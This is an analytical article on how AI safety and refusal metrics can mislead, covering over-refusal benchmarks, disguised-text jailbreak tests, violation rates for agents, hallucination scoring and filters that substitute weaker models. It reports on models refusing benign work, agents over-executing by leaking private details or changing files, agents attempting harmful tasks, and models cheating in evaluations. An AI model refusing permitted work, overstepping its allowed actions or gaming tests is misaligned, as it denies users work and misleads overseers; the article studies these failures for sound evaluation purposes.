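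Grok's lead over Sonnet may also be partly chance. Each tier has only 47 prompts, and the repeats add little information if a model usually responds the same way each time. In that case, the 11-point difference between the two models has a standard error of roughly 9 points. The 75-point gap between Grok and Kimi is much too large to be due to chance.

The rates also depend on anything between the user and the model, such as a filter. On the control prompts, a filter on Anthropic's side produced every refusal from the company's four models. On the main prompts, the judges classified 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals as citing safety policy. Weidener and colleagues also tried four other instructions on five of the models, using 36 of the prompts. The two Anthropic models' refusal rates moved by less than 7 points, while Amazon Nova Pro's rose from zero to 87% when the instruction told it to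 refuse if in doubt. This suggests that a filter working separately from the model produced most of the Anthropic refusals. If so, the change between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 may have been a change of filter.

A refusal rate for a product with filters needs a date as well as a model name, because the filters can change quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that, a day after Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, the question "What is protein?" moved a user to a less capable model. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer.

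The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and write that they had already encountered uneven refusals in practice. They have an interest in models that refuse less. They have published the main prompts, code and results so sceptics can repeat the study, but have kept the text of the control prompts private.

Some of the study's numbers are also inconsistent. One passage gives the range of refusal rates as 0.6% to 94.9%, but the table gives 0.1% to 94.6%. According to another passage, all 23 of Opus 4.7's new refusals were of benign prompts. The figure of 21 fits the table better, since 21 of 47 is 45% and the benign rate rose by 43 points.

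The study also defines a refusal in three ways. The table counts direct and indirect refusals, while the definition in the methods section counts direct refusals and unusable responses. Under the methods section's definition, GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on dual-use prompts would be 31% instead of 42%, and Kimi's and Grok's rates would hardly change. The choice of definition mattered most in the test of other instructions, where one judge labelled many long technical answers as unusable. With no instruction, DeepSeek R1's refusal rate was 93% if answers labelled unusable counted as refusals and 15% if they didn't.

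### Giving benign requests the same disguise

Many jailbreak tests contain no benign requests. One common kind disguises the text of harmful requests to test whether a model's safety training still works on unfamiliar-looking input, and reports how often the model refuses. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (September 2026) disguised benign requests in the same way. They tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones with matching themes. The last column of the table is J for the disguised requests, which the study calls the harm gap.

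| Model | Harmful refused, plain text | Benign refused, plain text | Harmful refused, disguised | Benign refused, disguised | J, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% | 0.28 |

All four models refuse at least 91% of the disguised harmful requests, so a test containing only those requests would make them look about equally safe. Llama scores best on such a test, but it refuses benign requests just as often, so its refusals no longer distinguish the two. Disguising the text raises Mistral's refusals of harmful requests from 38% to 91%, which makes it look much safer, but its refusals of benign requests rise by even more.

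The standard wording that these tests put around disguised text can itself cause refusals. Zhang and colleagues tested that wording with ordinary text inside it. Llama refused 83% of the benign requests, up from 10% without the wording, while Qwen refused 12%, about the same as before. Most of the extra refusals therefore came from the wording for Llama and from the disguise for Qwen.

The study also compared released versions of Tülu 3 from three successive training stages, all built on the same base model. Between the first stage and the last, refusals of disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, and refusals of disguised benign requests fell from 79% to 48%. J rose from 0.20 to 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.14 to 0.38. The model refused five fewer harmful requests, which could be chance (p = 0.06). A test with no benign requests would therefore show no change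 or a slight decline, even though the model had become much better at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones. This doesn't strictly violate the right-direction condition, because the model did get worse on those five requests.

The comparison of the four models uses only one form of disguise. Llama's J was 0.18 with another, so its complete failure to distinguish harmful from harmless requests depends on the disguise as well as the model. Larger models may also behave differently. Refusing disguised text may be sensible, since few honest users send it, and Zhang and colleagues take no position on that. They argue that a score based only on harmful requests can't separate a model that refuses anything in disguise from one that recognises the harm underneath.

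They also list twelve flaws they found in such measurements, including their own. Six made models look safer than they were. They think the reason is structural, because a broken safety test tends to show no successful attacks, and few people look for bugs when the results are good.

### Partial compliance and safe completions

J still counts every response as either a refusal or not, which hides differences that RefusalBench's five-step scale captures. DeepSeek R1 refused none of the dual-use prompts and Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.4% of them, so their refusal rates are almost identical. But Llama answered 98% in full, while R1 answered 59% in full and 36% only in part, leaving out something substantial and adding caveats. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers to 64%. Of the 18 models that Weidener and colleagues class as frontier, nine refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and answered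 at least a tenth of them in part.

A partial answer may be the best response to a dual-use question, or it may be a complete set of instructions with a disclaimer, and the labels don't distinguish the two. The nine models gave 540 partial answers. The judges found a safety reason in only about a third of them, so many may have been partial for other reasons, such as missing information. Weidener and colleagues leave the content of the answers to a follow-up study.

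In 2025, OpenAI adopted a training method it calls safe completions. The training is based on whether the model's output is safe, rather than whether the request is allowed or forbidden, and the model learns to be as helpful as it can within the safety policy. OpenAI argues that a hard line between answering and refusing works poorly when the user's intent is unclear, especially in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general explanation may be harmless but detailed instructions dangerous.

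The matching metric, not_unsafe, is the share of responses that contain nothing unsafe under OpenAI's policies, as judged by another language model. In a made-up example, an old model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and gives unsafe answers to the other 10. A new model refuses 60, gives safe general answers to 38 and gives unsafe answers to two. The new model is safer, and not_unsafe rises from 90% to 98%, but the refusal rate falls from 90% to 60%.

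On its own, however, not_unsafe has the same weakness as a refusal rate on harmful requests, because a model that refuses everything produces nothing unsafe and scores 100%. The metric also gives mild and serious policy breaches the same weight. For example, OpenAI found that a GPT-5 model did significantly worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o, in one category of sexual content. Researchers who read the responses agreed that they broke the policy but judged them low in severity.

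### Reporting both kinds of mistake

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish a measure of over-refusal next to their measure of harmful responses. Anthropic's main measure is the harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests for which the response did not help with the harm. Like not_unsafe, it gives credit for a safe answer as well as for a refusal. The harmful and benign requests cover the same 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic gave these figures in July 2026, first for the model with no added instructions and then with the instructions it uses on its website, Claude.ai:

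| Model | Harmless responses, no instructions | Over-refusal, no instructions | Harmless responses, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 98.51% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 0.35% | 98.79% | 0.55% |

A model that refused everything would score 100% in all four columns, but it would clearly not be a good model. The pairs also show tradeoffs that a single rate would not show. The website's instructions raise every model's harmless response rate, but they also raise over-refusal, by about one benign request in 100 for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 over-refuses less than the older Opus 4.8 but gives harmful responses slightly more often, which Anthropic attributes mainly to overly detailed answers about illegal drugs and eating disorders.

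These tests leave out the filters that Anthropic adds when it releases a model, and for some users the filters affect refusals more than the model does. Fable 5's over-refusal rate in the table is one in 10,000, but *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* says that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions asked by the testing firm Vals AI. Vals AI asked different questions, some of which may have been risky, but a difference that large probably comes mostly from the filters. Anthropic said in September 2026 that the filters on Fable 5.1 make fewer mistakes than those on Fable 5 did at launch but will still block some benign requests. A biologist choosing a model would need the over-refusal rate for the model and its filters together.

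OpenAI plots GPT-6 Astra's safe completion rate against a measure of helpfulness on legitimate requests, and reports that Astra adds fewer needless or judgmental caveats than its predecessors. These tests also leave out the safeguards around the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can apply a stricter boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, so its refusal rate depends partly on who is asking.

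### What a refusal rate is still good for

When every request on the list clearly calls for a refusal, a low refusal rate shows a problem even without a benign comparison, as with a model that refuses one control prompt in 75. A high rate on the same list is weaker evidence. Kimi refused all 75, but it also refused 92% of the benign prompts in the main test. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those requests are for help that OpenAI forbids, so the increase is a real gain on that set. Readers would also need results on legitimate cybersecurity requests to tell whether Astra has become more discerning, and not just more cautious about the whole subject.

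Refusal rates are also useful to people who need to know whether a model will do the work. In automated protein design, a single refusal can stop a chain of steps. On the benign prompts in RefusalBench, Grok 4.20 refused 3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32%. If a run needs the model to comply at each of ten steps and refusals are independent, about 74% of runs finish at the first rate and about 2% at the second. In practice, refusals cluster by task. Anthropic's models refused 10% of the benign requests about predicting a protein's structure and 84% of those about designing enzymes, so a laboratory needs the rate for its own kind of work.

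Results from ability tests should also include a refusal rate, because a model's score can change a great deal if testers drop the questions it refused.

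## Rates that count only the cases a system answers

Violation rates, accuracy scores and hallucination rates often leave out the cases that a system declined. In the general formula, *c*ᵢ is then 1 only if the system answered case *i*. The result is a selective denominator, meaning one that depends on which cases the system answered.

Systems tend to decline tasks that are hard, look risky or touch a subject their filters cover, and violations may be more or less common on those tasks than on the rest. If two systems decline different tasks, their rates cover different sets of tasks, even if the testers gave both the same list.

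### An agent that takes on more work

Suppose testers give the same 100 tasks to an old and a new version of an agent. The old version declines 40 of them, and the new version attempts all 100.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks taken | 60 | 100 |
| Tasks with a violation | 3 | 6 |
| Violation rate on tasks taken | 5% | 6% |
| Violation rate on the 60 tasks both took | 5% | 3.3% (2 of 60) |
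| Violation rate on the other 40 tasks | none | 10% (4 of 40) |

The new agent has a higher overall rate than the old one, 6% against 5%, but a lower rate on the tasks both agents took. Its 6% is a weighted average, 0.6 × 3.3% + 0.4 × 10%, where the 10% is its rate on tasks the old agent did not take.

A common-case comparison, which uses only the shared tasks, makes the two rates comparable but ignores what the new agent did on the other 40 tasks. The new agent could have committed a violation on all of them and still have scored 3.3%. The shared set also shrinks as more systems are compared, because it includes only the tasks that none of them declined. In this example, the gap is a single violation, which could easily be chance.

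Another approach keeps all 100 tasks and asks what the old agent might have done on the 40 it declined. If *V* is the number of violations, *D* the number of declined tasks and *N* the number of all tasks, then

lowest possible rate = *V* ÷ *N*

highest possible rate = (*V* + *D*) ÷ *N*

These worst-case bounds are 3% and 43% for the old agent. The new agent's 6% lies between them, so the results can't show which agent would commit fewer violations if both attempted everything. The old agent would have matched the new one with three violations on the 40 tasks it declined, a rate of 7.5%. A larger test wouldn't in itself narrow the gap between the bounds, which always equals the share of tasks declined.

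The bounds shouldn't be used if attempting the 40 tasks was itself a mistake. Suppose each one asked the agent to delete records that the company must keep. The old agent handled all 40 correctly, so its rate over the whole test is 3%. The new agent shouldn't have started any of them, and if every attempt counts as a violation, its rate is 42% (the 40 attempts plus the two violations on shared tasks). The common-case comparison would still favour the new agent.

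If the 40 tasks were ordinary work, the old agent left them all undone, while the new one did 36 without a violation and committed violations on the other four. Which is better depends on how bad a violation is compared with an undone task. Suppose they are equally bad, and the new agent's two violations on the shared tasks occurred on tasks where the old agent also committed violations. The new agent is then at least as good on all 100 tasks and better on 37. Yet the violation rate rises from 5% for the old agent to 6% for the new one, so the metric fails the right-direction condition.

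### Unanswered runs in Era by Eon

Era by Eon is a product that simulates a company's business software, including customer records, support tickets and chat channels. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, used it to test whether agents would carry out harmful business requests or believe misleading records. Their software recorded every change an agent attempted and blocked it before it took effect. They ran 19 models three times on each of 41 tasks, for 2,337 runs.

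Of these runs, 2,304 produced a usable answer, and 918 of those (40%) contained a violation. The other 33 failed because the model used the wrong format or refused to start, the provider's service returned an error, or the conversation grew too long. Sadon and colleagues leave these runs out of the denominator but report how many there were for each model. They acknowledge that this favours models that refuse to start hard tasks. The effect on the overall rate is small, since it would be 39.3% if none of the 33 runs were counted as violations and 40.7% if all of them were.

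The bounds are wider for some individual models. Claude Fable 5.1 left six runs unanswered, and its published rate of 38% could be from 37% to 41% over all 123 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 has a published rate of 22%, which would rise to 24% if its three unanswered runs counted as violations. But in all three it had refused to start a task in which a user presses the agent to purge records that company policy says to keep, and refusing that user is correct. Counting the three runs as correct gives 21%. Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate would therefore penalise the model for refusing correctly.

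An agent can also decline the work and still submit an answer, and that run stays in the denominator as free of violations. Amazon's Nova Pro had a violation rate of 23%, close to GPT-6 Astra's 22%, but it did the task correctly in only 30 runs, compared with Astra's 88. In another 64 runs, Nova Pro committed no violation but didn't achieve the goal, because it declined the work or got it wrong. Among the runs that ended in either a correct result or a violation, 48% of Nova Pro's were violations, compared with 23% of Astra's. That ratio also counts only selected runs, but it suggests that Nova Pro's violation rate is low in large part because so many of its runs ended with neither a violation nor a correct result.

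Sadon and colleagues include matched controls, which they call safe twins, for several tasks. The requested action in a safe twin is proper, and refusing it counts as a violation. Only seven of the 918 runs with violations were refusals of safe twins, so the controls barely raised the violation rates of models that avoid work.

Testers also need to define "unanswered", because an agent can stop partway through a task. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that, on several biology benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. The median was four commands run before the model was blocked. An agent could break a rule during those steps, and a rate that excludes the whole run would not count the violation.

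### More correct answers and more false ones

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. Tests of factual knowledge usually sort responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, such as "I don't know". In this made-up example, a new model answers 25 more questions out of 100 than an old one.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 55 |
| Wrong | 10 | 20 |
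| Abstained | 50 | 25 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 20% | 27% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 17% | 44% |

The new model knows more and also makes more false claims. Each of the last three rows could reasonably be called a hallucination rate, but they differ a lot in how much worse they make the new model look. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about people, places and other entities, uses the second kind for its broadest measure, subtracting abstentions from the total before dividing.

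The rate in the last row can rise even if the model makes no additional false claims. Suppose the new model had made only the old model's 10 mistakes and had correctly answered 15 questions that the old model abstained on. It would be better on those 15 questions and no worse on the rest, but the rate would rise from 10/60 (17%) to 10/45 (22%) because the denominator shrinks as the model gets more questions right. This rate therefore fails the right-direction condition.

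Correct and incorrect answers both increased with Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on a test of factual knowledge was 7 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8's, while its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. The company attributes the higher hallucination rate to Opus 5 answering more often when uncertain.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models keep hallucinating partly because most evaluations reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so guessing is never worse than abstaining, however unsure the model is. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several prominent benchmarks graded this way, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's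 Last Exam.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If each one costs *t* points, the expected score from guessing is *p* − *t*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when

*p* > *t* ÷ (1 + *t*)

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is more than 75% sure. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) uses a one-point penalty. Its index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. In the example above, the index rises from 30 to 35 because the new model's additional correct answers outnumber its additional mistakes. With a penalty of three points, the score would fall from 10 to −5. A pharmacist would probably want a larger penalty than a quiz player would.

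A single index can also give very different models the same score. A model that abstains on every question scores zero, and so does one that answers every question and gets half wrong, so readers need to know the share of questions each model attempted. Among the models tested in *AA-Omniscience*, the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious 65%.

Kalai and colleagues want developers of the dominant benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few more hallucination tests won't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. Rewarding guesses is also a problem in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which the model states its confidence along with its answer. The reward combines correctness with a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence has a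 penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.01 for a wrong answer given with 10% confidence. The method improved accuracy and how closely the stated confidence matched the results.

### The Refusal Index

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, try to separate how well a model chooses which questions to decline from how many it declines. For each question *i*, let *r*ᵢ be the probability that the model declines and *w*ᵢ the probability that its answer would be wrong. Then

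Refusal Index = correlation between the ranks of *r*ᵢ and the ranks of *w*ᵢ

The index is 1 if the questions the model is most likely to decline are exactly those it is most likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two are unrelated. It uses only ranks, so it stays the same if the model becomes uniformly more cautious.

A single answer doesn't reveal these probabilities, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two passes. In the first, the model may decline to answer. In the second, they ask it the declined questions again and tell it that it must answer. They then know, for every question, whether the model declined and whether its answer was wrong, and can count the four combinations.

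To get from four counts to a correlation, they assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to decline it and one for its difficulty. The scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model declines when the first score passes one cutoff, and errs when the second passes another. The overall rates of declining and error fix the cutoffs, which leaves ρ as the only unknown. The researchers choose the ρ that makes the four counts most likely and convert it to a rank correlation:

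Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

Suppose a model declines 50 of 100 questions and would get 50 wrong if it answered them all. If it would get 25 of the declined questions wrong, it has done no better than chance and its index is 0. If it would get 35 of them wrong, ρ is about 0.59 and the index is about 0.57. If it would get all 50 wrong, the index is 1.

The researchers tested 16 older models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Four of the results most clearly show the problem with counting only the questions a model answers.

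| Model | Declined | Correct, all questions | Correct, questions answered | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 36% | 38% | 59% | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 9% | 58% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 34% | 36% | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 2% | 37% | 0.52 |

Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were equally accurate on the questions they answered, but Qwen3 answered about four times as many correctly. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku were also about equally accurate on those they answered, although Haiku declined nearly every question. The two Claude models score higher on the index because their refusals matched their errors better.

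Pan and colleagues tested whether the index depends on the refusal rate by giving models four sets of instructions that encouraged different amounts of caution. The index varied much less than the other measures. Its standard deviation averaged 8% of its mean, compared with 19% for accuracy on answered questions and 29% for accuracy on all questions.

The index isn't a general measure of quality, since Claude 3.5 Haiku ties for first place with 2% of the questions right. Its rankings of models were also less consistent across eight test settings than rankings based on plain accuracy (0.47 against 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). It did better only after the researchers statistically removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate from every measure. The published results also contain an error, because the estimate for one model, Gemma 3 12B, is 0.25, which is outside its confidence interval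 of −0.07 to 0.19.

Pan and colleagues warn that the index may not work for safety refusals. A model that declines a dangerous request may be able to answer it correctly, so its likely error rate is irrelevant to whether it should decline. The second pass could still be useful for agents. If testers could get the old agent to attempt its 40 declined tasks in a simulation that blocks every change, they could replace the bounds of 3% and 43% with a single estimate. That estimate would be valid only if the agent acted as it would have if it had chosen to attempt the tasks.

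### Refusals as failures

Testers can avoid counting only the answered cases by scoring every refusal as a failure. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) did this in *Beyond Success Rate*, a study of security agents. One of their tests, Cybench, has 39 hacking challenges, and most models made 117 attempts, three at each challenge. The last column below shows the success rate recalculated without the refusals.

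| Model | Attempts refused | Success, refusals as failures | Success, refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 86% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 66% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | undefined |

GPT-5.6 Sol moves from near the bottom to a tie for first place, based on 11 attempts. The recalculated rates in the last column are probably too high. The study identifies refusals partly by searching failed attempts for phrases of apology or inability, so an agent that tried hard and then reported that it couldn't solve the challenge might be counted as refusing. Successful attempts never count as refusals, so such errors can only raise the recalculated rate.

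Kassianik and colleagues attribute Fable 5's 0% on Cybench to its filters and don't treat it as evidence that the model lacks the ability. In their other test, which asks agents to investigate past attacks on a company, Fable 5 earned 88% of the points and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 91%. The 0% is the useful figure for a security team choosing a product, because the product did none of the work, but it reveals almost nothing about how dangerous the model would be if an attacker got past its filters.

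*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) calculates refusal rates over all attempts, but its pass rate for models' judgments of whether a biology task is safe counts only runs that returned a valid decision. In one set-up with GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks before the model could judge them, so the pass rate for legitimate tasks covers at most the other 60%.

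### How evaluators scored Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5's scores on some tests depended heavily on how evaluators treated the answers that Claude Opus 4.8 gave in its place.

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its index of ten benchmarks, the highest of any model. That score includes answers from Opus 4.8, which replaced Fable 5 on about 8% of tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, but Opus 4.8 handled 9% of the questions and so may have earned up to 9 of the 53 points.

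Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) says the substitute, Opus 4.8, mainly affected four benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with the substitute's help and ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th, so Opus 4.8 had correctly answered about 38% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because the index contains few questions that trigger the safeguards.

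*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of more than 1,000 professional tasks, separates the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself from those that its safeguards diverted to a weaker model. On the tasks it completed itself, Fable 5 passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On the diverted tasks, the pass rate was 17.6%. Over both groups, Fable 5 had a composite rate of 22.0% and GPT-5.5 had 24.0%. GPT-5.5 did about equally well with and without the diverted tasks, which suggests that they weren't much harder than the rest and that the lower rate on them came mainly from the weaker substitute. The figures aren't fully consistent, however, because 22.8% and 17.6% average to 22.0% only if the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, and the reported refusal rate was 35%.

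Vals AI's results for the next version make it possible to calculate all three kinds of score from one test. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that substitutes helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in a benchmark called SRE Bench. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Scoring method | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| Tasks with a substitute count as failures | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
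| Only tasks without a substitute | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |

The blended score is right for customers who leave the substitute switched on, and the second score is right for those who don't. The third covers only the quarter of the tasks where the safeguards didn't intervene, so it can't be used as Fable 5.1's score without safeguards. That score could be anywhere from 11% to 85%, according to the worst-case bounds.

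Like refusal rates, these scores can change when the developer adjusts the filters. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later re-released it with added safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that its score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, then fell by more than 10 points, to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in debugging from system logs and similar data, where the score fell from 70% to 50%. The score for the other part of the test fell by 2 points. Mercor suggests that the re-released model struggles with diagnosis, but a filter that misclassifies debugging as security work would produce the same pattern without any change in the model's ability. Comparing scores from before and after the re-release doesn't show which explanation is right.

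## Agents that do more and so have more chances to do harm

Even if an agent accepts every task, its violation rate can depend on how far it gets with each one. Exposure is the number of times a system could have committed a violation. An agent that gives up early has little exposure, so it may have a low violation rate without being careful.

### Violations per run, per step and per completed task

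If every step has the same independent chance *p* of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A weak agent with a 2% risk per step that stalls after 5 steps commits a violation in 1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6% of runs. A strong agent with half that risk per step, 1%, that works for 40 steps does so in 1 − 0.99^40 = 33% of runs, more than three times as often.

The table below also assumes that, out of 100 tasks, the weak agent finishes 10 and the strong one finishes 80.

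| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in 100 runs | 500 | 4,000 |
| Expected violations | 10 | 40 |
| Runs with a violation | 9.6% | 33% |
| Violations per 100 steps | 2 | 1 |
| Violations per completed task | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Someone about to hand over a task needs the per-run rate, and the strong agent's higher rate is a good reason for caution. A developer checking whether training has made a model more careful needs the per-step rate. The rate per completed task is more useful to a company with a fixed amount of work, because the weak agent would commit about twice as many violations in completing it.

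The definition of a case determines whether the per-run rate fails the right-direction condition. If each step is a case, the strong agent could be at least as careful as the weak agent at every step the weak agent reached and still score worse. If each run is a case, someone has to decide whether a finished task with a violation is better than a stalled task without one.

The per-step rate can fall without the agent becoming any safer. If the strong agent started rereading a file after every action, its runs would have 80 steps and its rate would halve to 0.5%, even though it committed just as many violations. Steps also differ in risk. Reading an email rarely breaks a rule, but sending one can, so an agent that stalls while reading provides little evidence about how it would handle the later steps.

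Comparing agents over the same number of steps removes some of these problems. Over 5 steps, the strong agent has a 4.9% chance of a violation, about half the weak agent's 9.6%. If the weak agent could continue for 40 steps at the same risk per step, its chance would be 55%. Testers can also vary the length of the work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents single tasks and chains of tasks, using longer chains to represent longer runs. However, an agent may still stall partway along a chain.

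Real violations also tend to cluster, which the formula doesn't account for. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes models that tried more than one way of cheating in a single run. If the strong agent's 40 violations all fell in 10 runs, its per-run rate would be 10% instead of 33%, while its per-step rate would stay at 1%. AISI's monitor labels both whole runs and single actions, so evaluators can calculate both rates.

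### Longer runs on ordinary tasks

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a testing system called HarnessAudit that records everything an agent does during a run as well as its final answer. Its 210 tasks are legitimate requests in areas such as finance, healthcare and software engineering, with rules about which tools and files the agent may use and what it may share. Violations rose with the number of actions, and agents that completed more of their work tended to follow the rules less well.

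The researchers also ran the same models in different harnesses, the software around a model that supplies its tools and controls what it can do. OpenClaw is open source, Codex is from OpenAI, and Claude Code is from Anthropic. In the table, both scores run from 0 to 1, and the safety score falls with each violation.

| Model | Completion, OpenClaw | Safety, OpenClaw | Completion, developer's harness | Safety, developer's harness |
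|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

GPT-5.4 completed more work in Codex but also broke more rules, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its taking substantially more actions there. In Claude Code, the Claude models completed more work and broke fewer rules. An agent can therefore do more without breaking more rules if the harness controls its actions well enough.

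Liu and colleagues also compare safety at fixed levels of completion. When agents completed at least 20% of a task, Kimi K2.6 had a safety score of 0.68 in OpenClaw and GPT-5.4 had 0.61. When they completed at least 80%, GPT-5.4 scored higher, with 0.40 to Kimi's 0.31. This comparison is fairer than one that mixes stalled and finished work, but the two models may have reached 80% on different tasks, so declined tasks could still skew the result.

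Long, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClawBench*, tested 17 agents on 134 personal-assistant tasks, 12 of which measure safety. In one safety case, the agent has to tell fellow travellers about a changed flight without revealing the medical and legal appointments in the same calendar. The score combines the two goals:

safety score = completion − deductions for violations (but never below zero)

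The score is zero for an agent that does nothing, so an agent can't look safe by stalling. But an agent that half finishes a task and leaks a password may also get zero, so the score doesn't separate harmless failures from harmful ones.

Kimi-K2.7-Code had the highest overall score, 76.0 out of 100, but scored 51.3 on the safety cases. GLM-5.1 scored 74.7 overall and had the highest safety score, 59.5. Long and colleagues conclude that safety doesn't rise steadily with ability. The unsafe runs often involved what they call over-execution, in which a capable agent gathers more information than it needs, passes on private details or changes files it should have left alone.

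With 12 safety cases, each case is worth 8.3 points, slightly more than the gap between Kimi and GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 also came second overall, so the results are hardly evidence that strong agents are less safe. The overall scores include the safety cases, so the two rankings aren't fully separate.

According to Long and colleagues, models such as GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes worked out the right action but stopped before sending an email or submitting a form. This caution lowers their completion scores but also avoids the steps most likely to cause harm. GLM-5.2 had the second-highest safety score, 58.6, though 12 cases aren't enough to establish how much of that came from stopping early.

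Stronger agents do not always take more steps. In the same tests, the smaller models often had longer runs than the best ones, repeating attempts and recovering poorly from errors, and still achieved less. Testers need to measure each agent's chances to do harm instead of assuming that they increase with ability.

### When the instruction itself is harmful

So far the agents have been breaking rules while doing legitimate work. When testers ask an agent to do something harmful, the score also depends on whether the agent can do it:

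harm rate = chance of attempting × chance of succeeding in an attempt

Suppose a weak agent attempts 60% of harmful tasks and succeeds in 20% of its attempts. Its harm rate is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. A strong agent attempts 30% but succeeds in 80% of those attempts, so its harm rate is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24.

The strong agent does twice as much harm as the weak agent on this test, even though it is half as willing to do harm. Its 24% is therefore not a sign of greater willingness. To do no more harm than the weak agent, it would have to attempt at most 15% of the tasks.

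Someone deciding whether to release the agent needs to know both its harm rate and its willingness to do harm, because its ability can change quickly. If better tools raised the weak agent's success rate to 80%, its harm rate would rise from 0.12 to 0.48 with no change in willingness.

To estimate willingness and ability separately, testers can also give the agent benign tasks that need the same skills. If the weak agent completes 20% of the benign tasks and 12% of the harmful ones, then 0.12 ÷ 0.20 gives 60%, the share of harmful tasks it was willing to attempt. This assumes that the benign tasks are as hard as the harmful ones, that the agent attempts all the benign tasks, and that it is no more likely to attempt harmful tasks it can do than those it can't.

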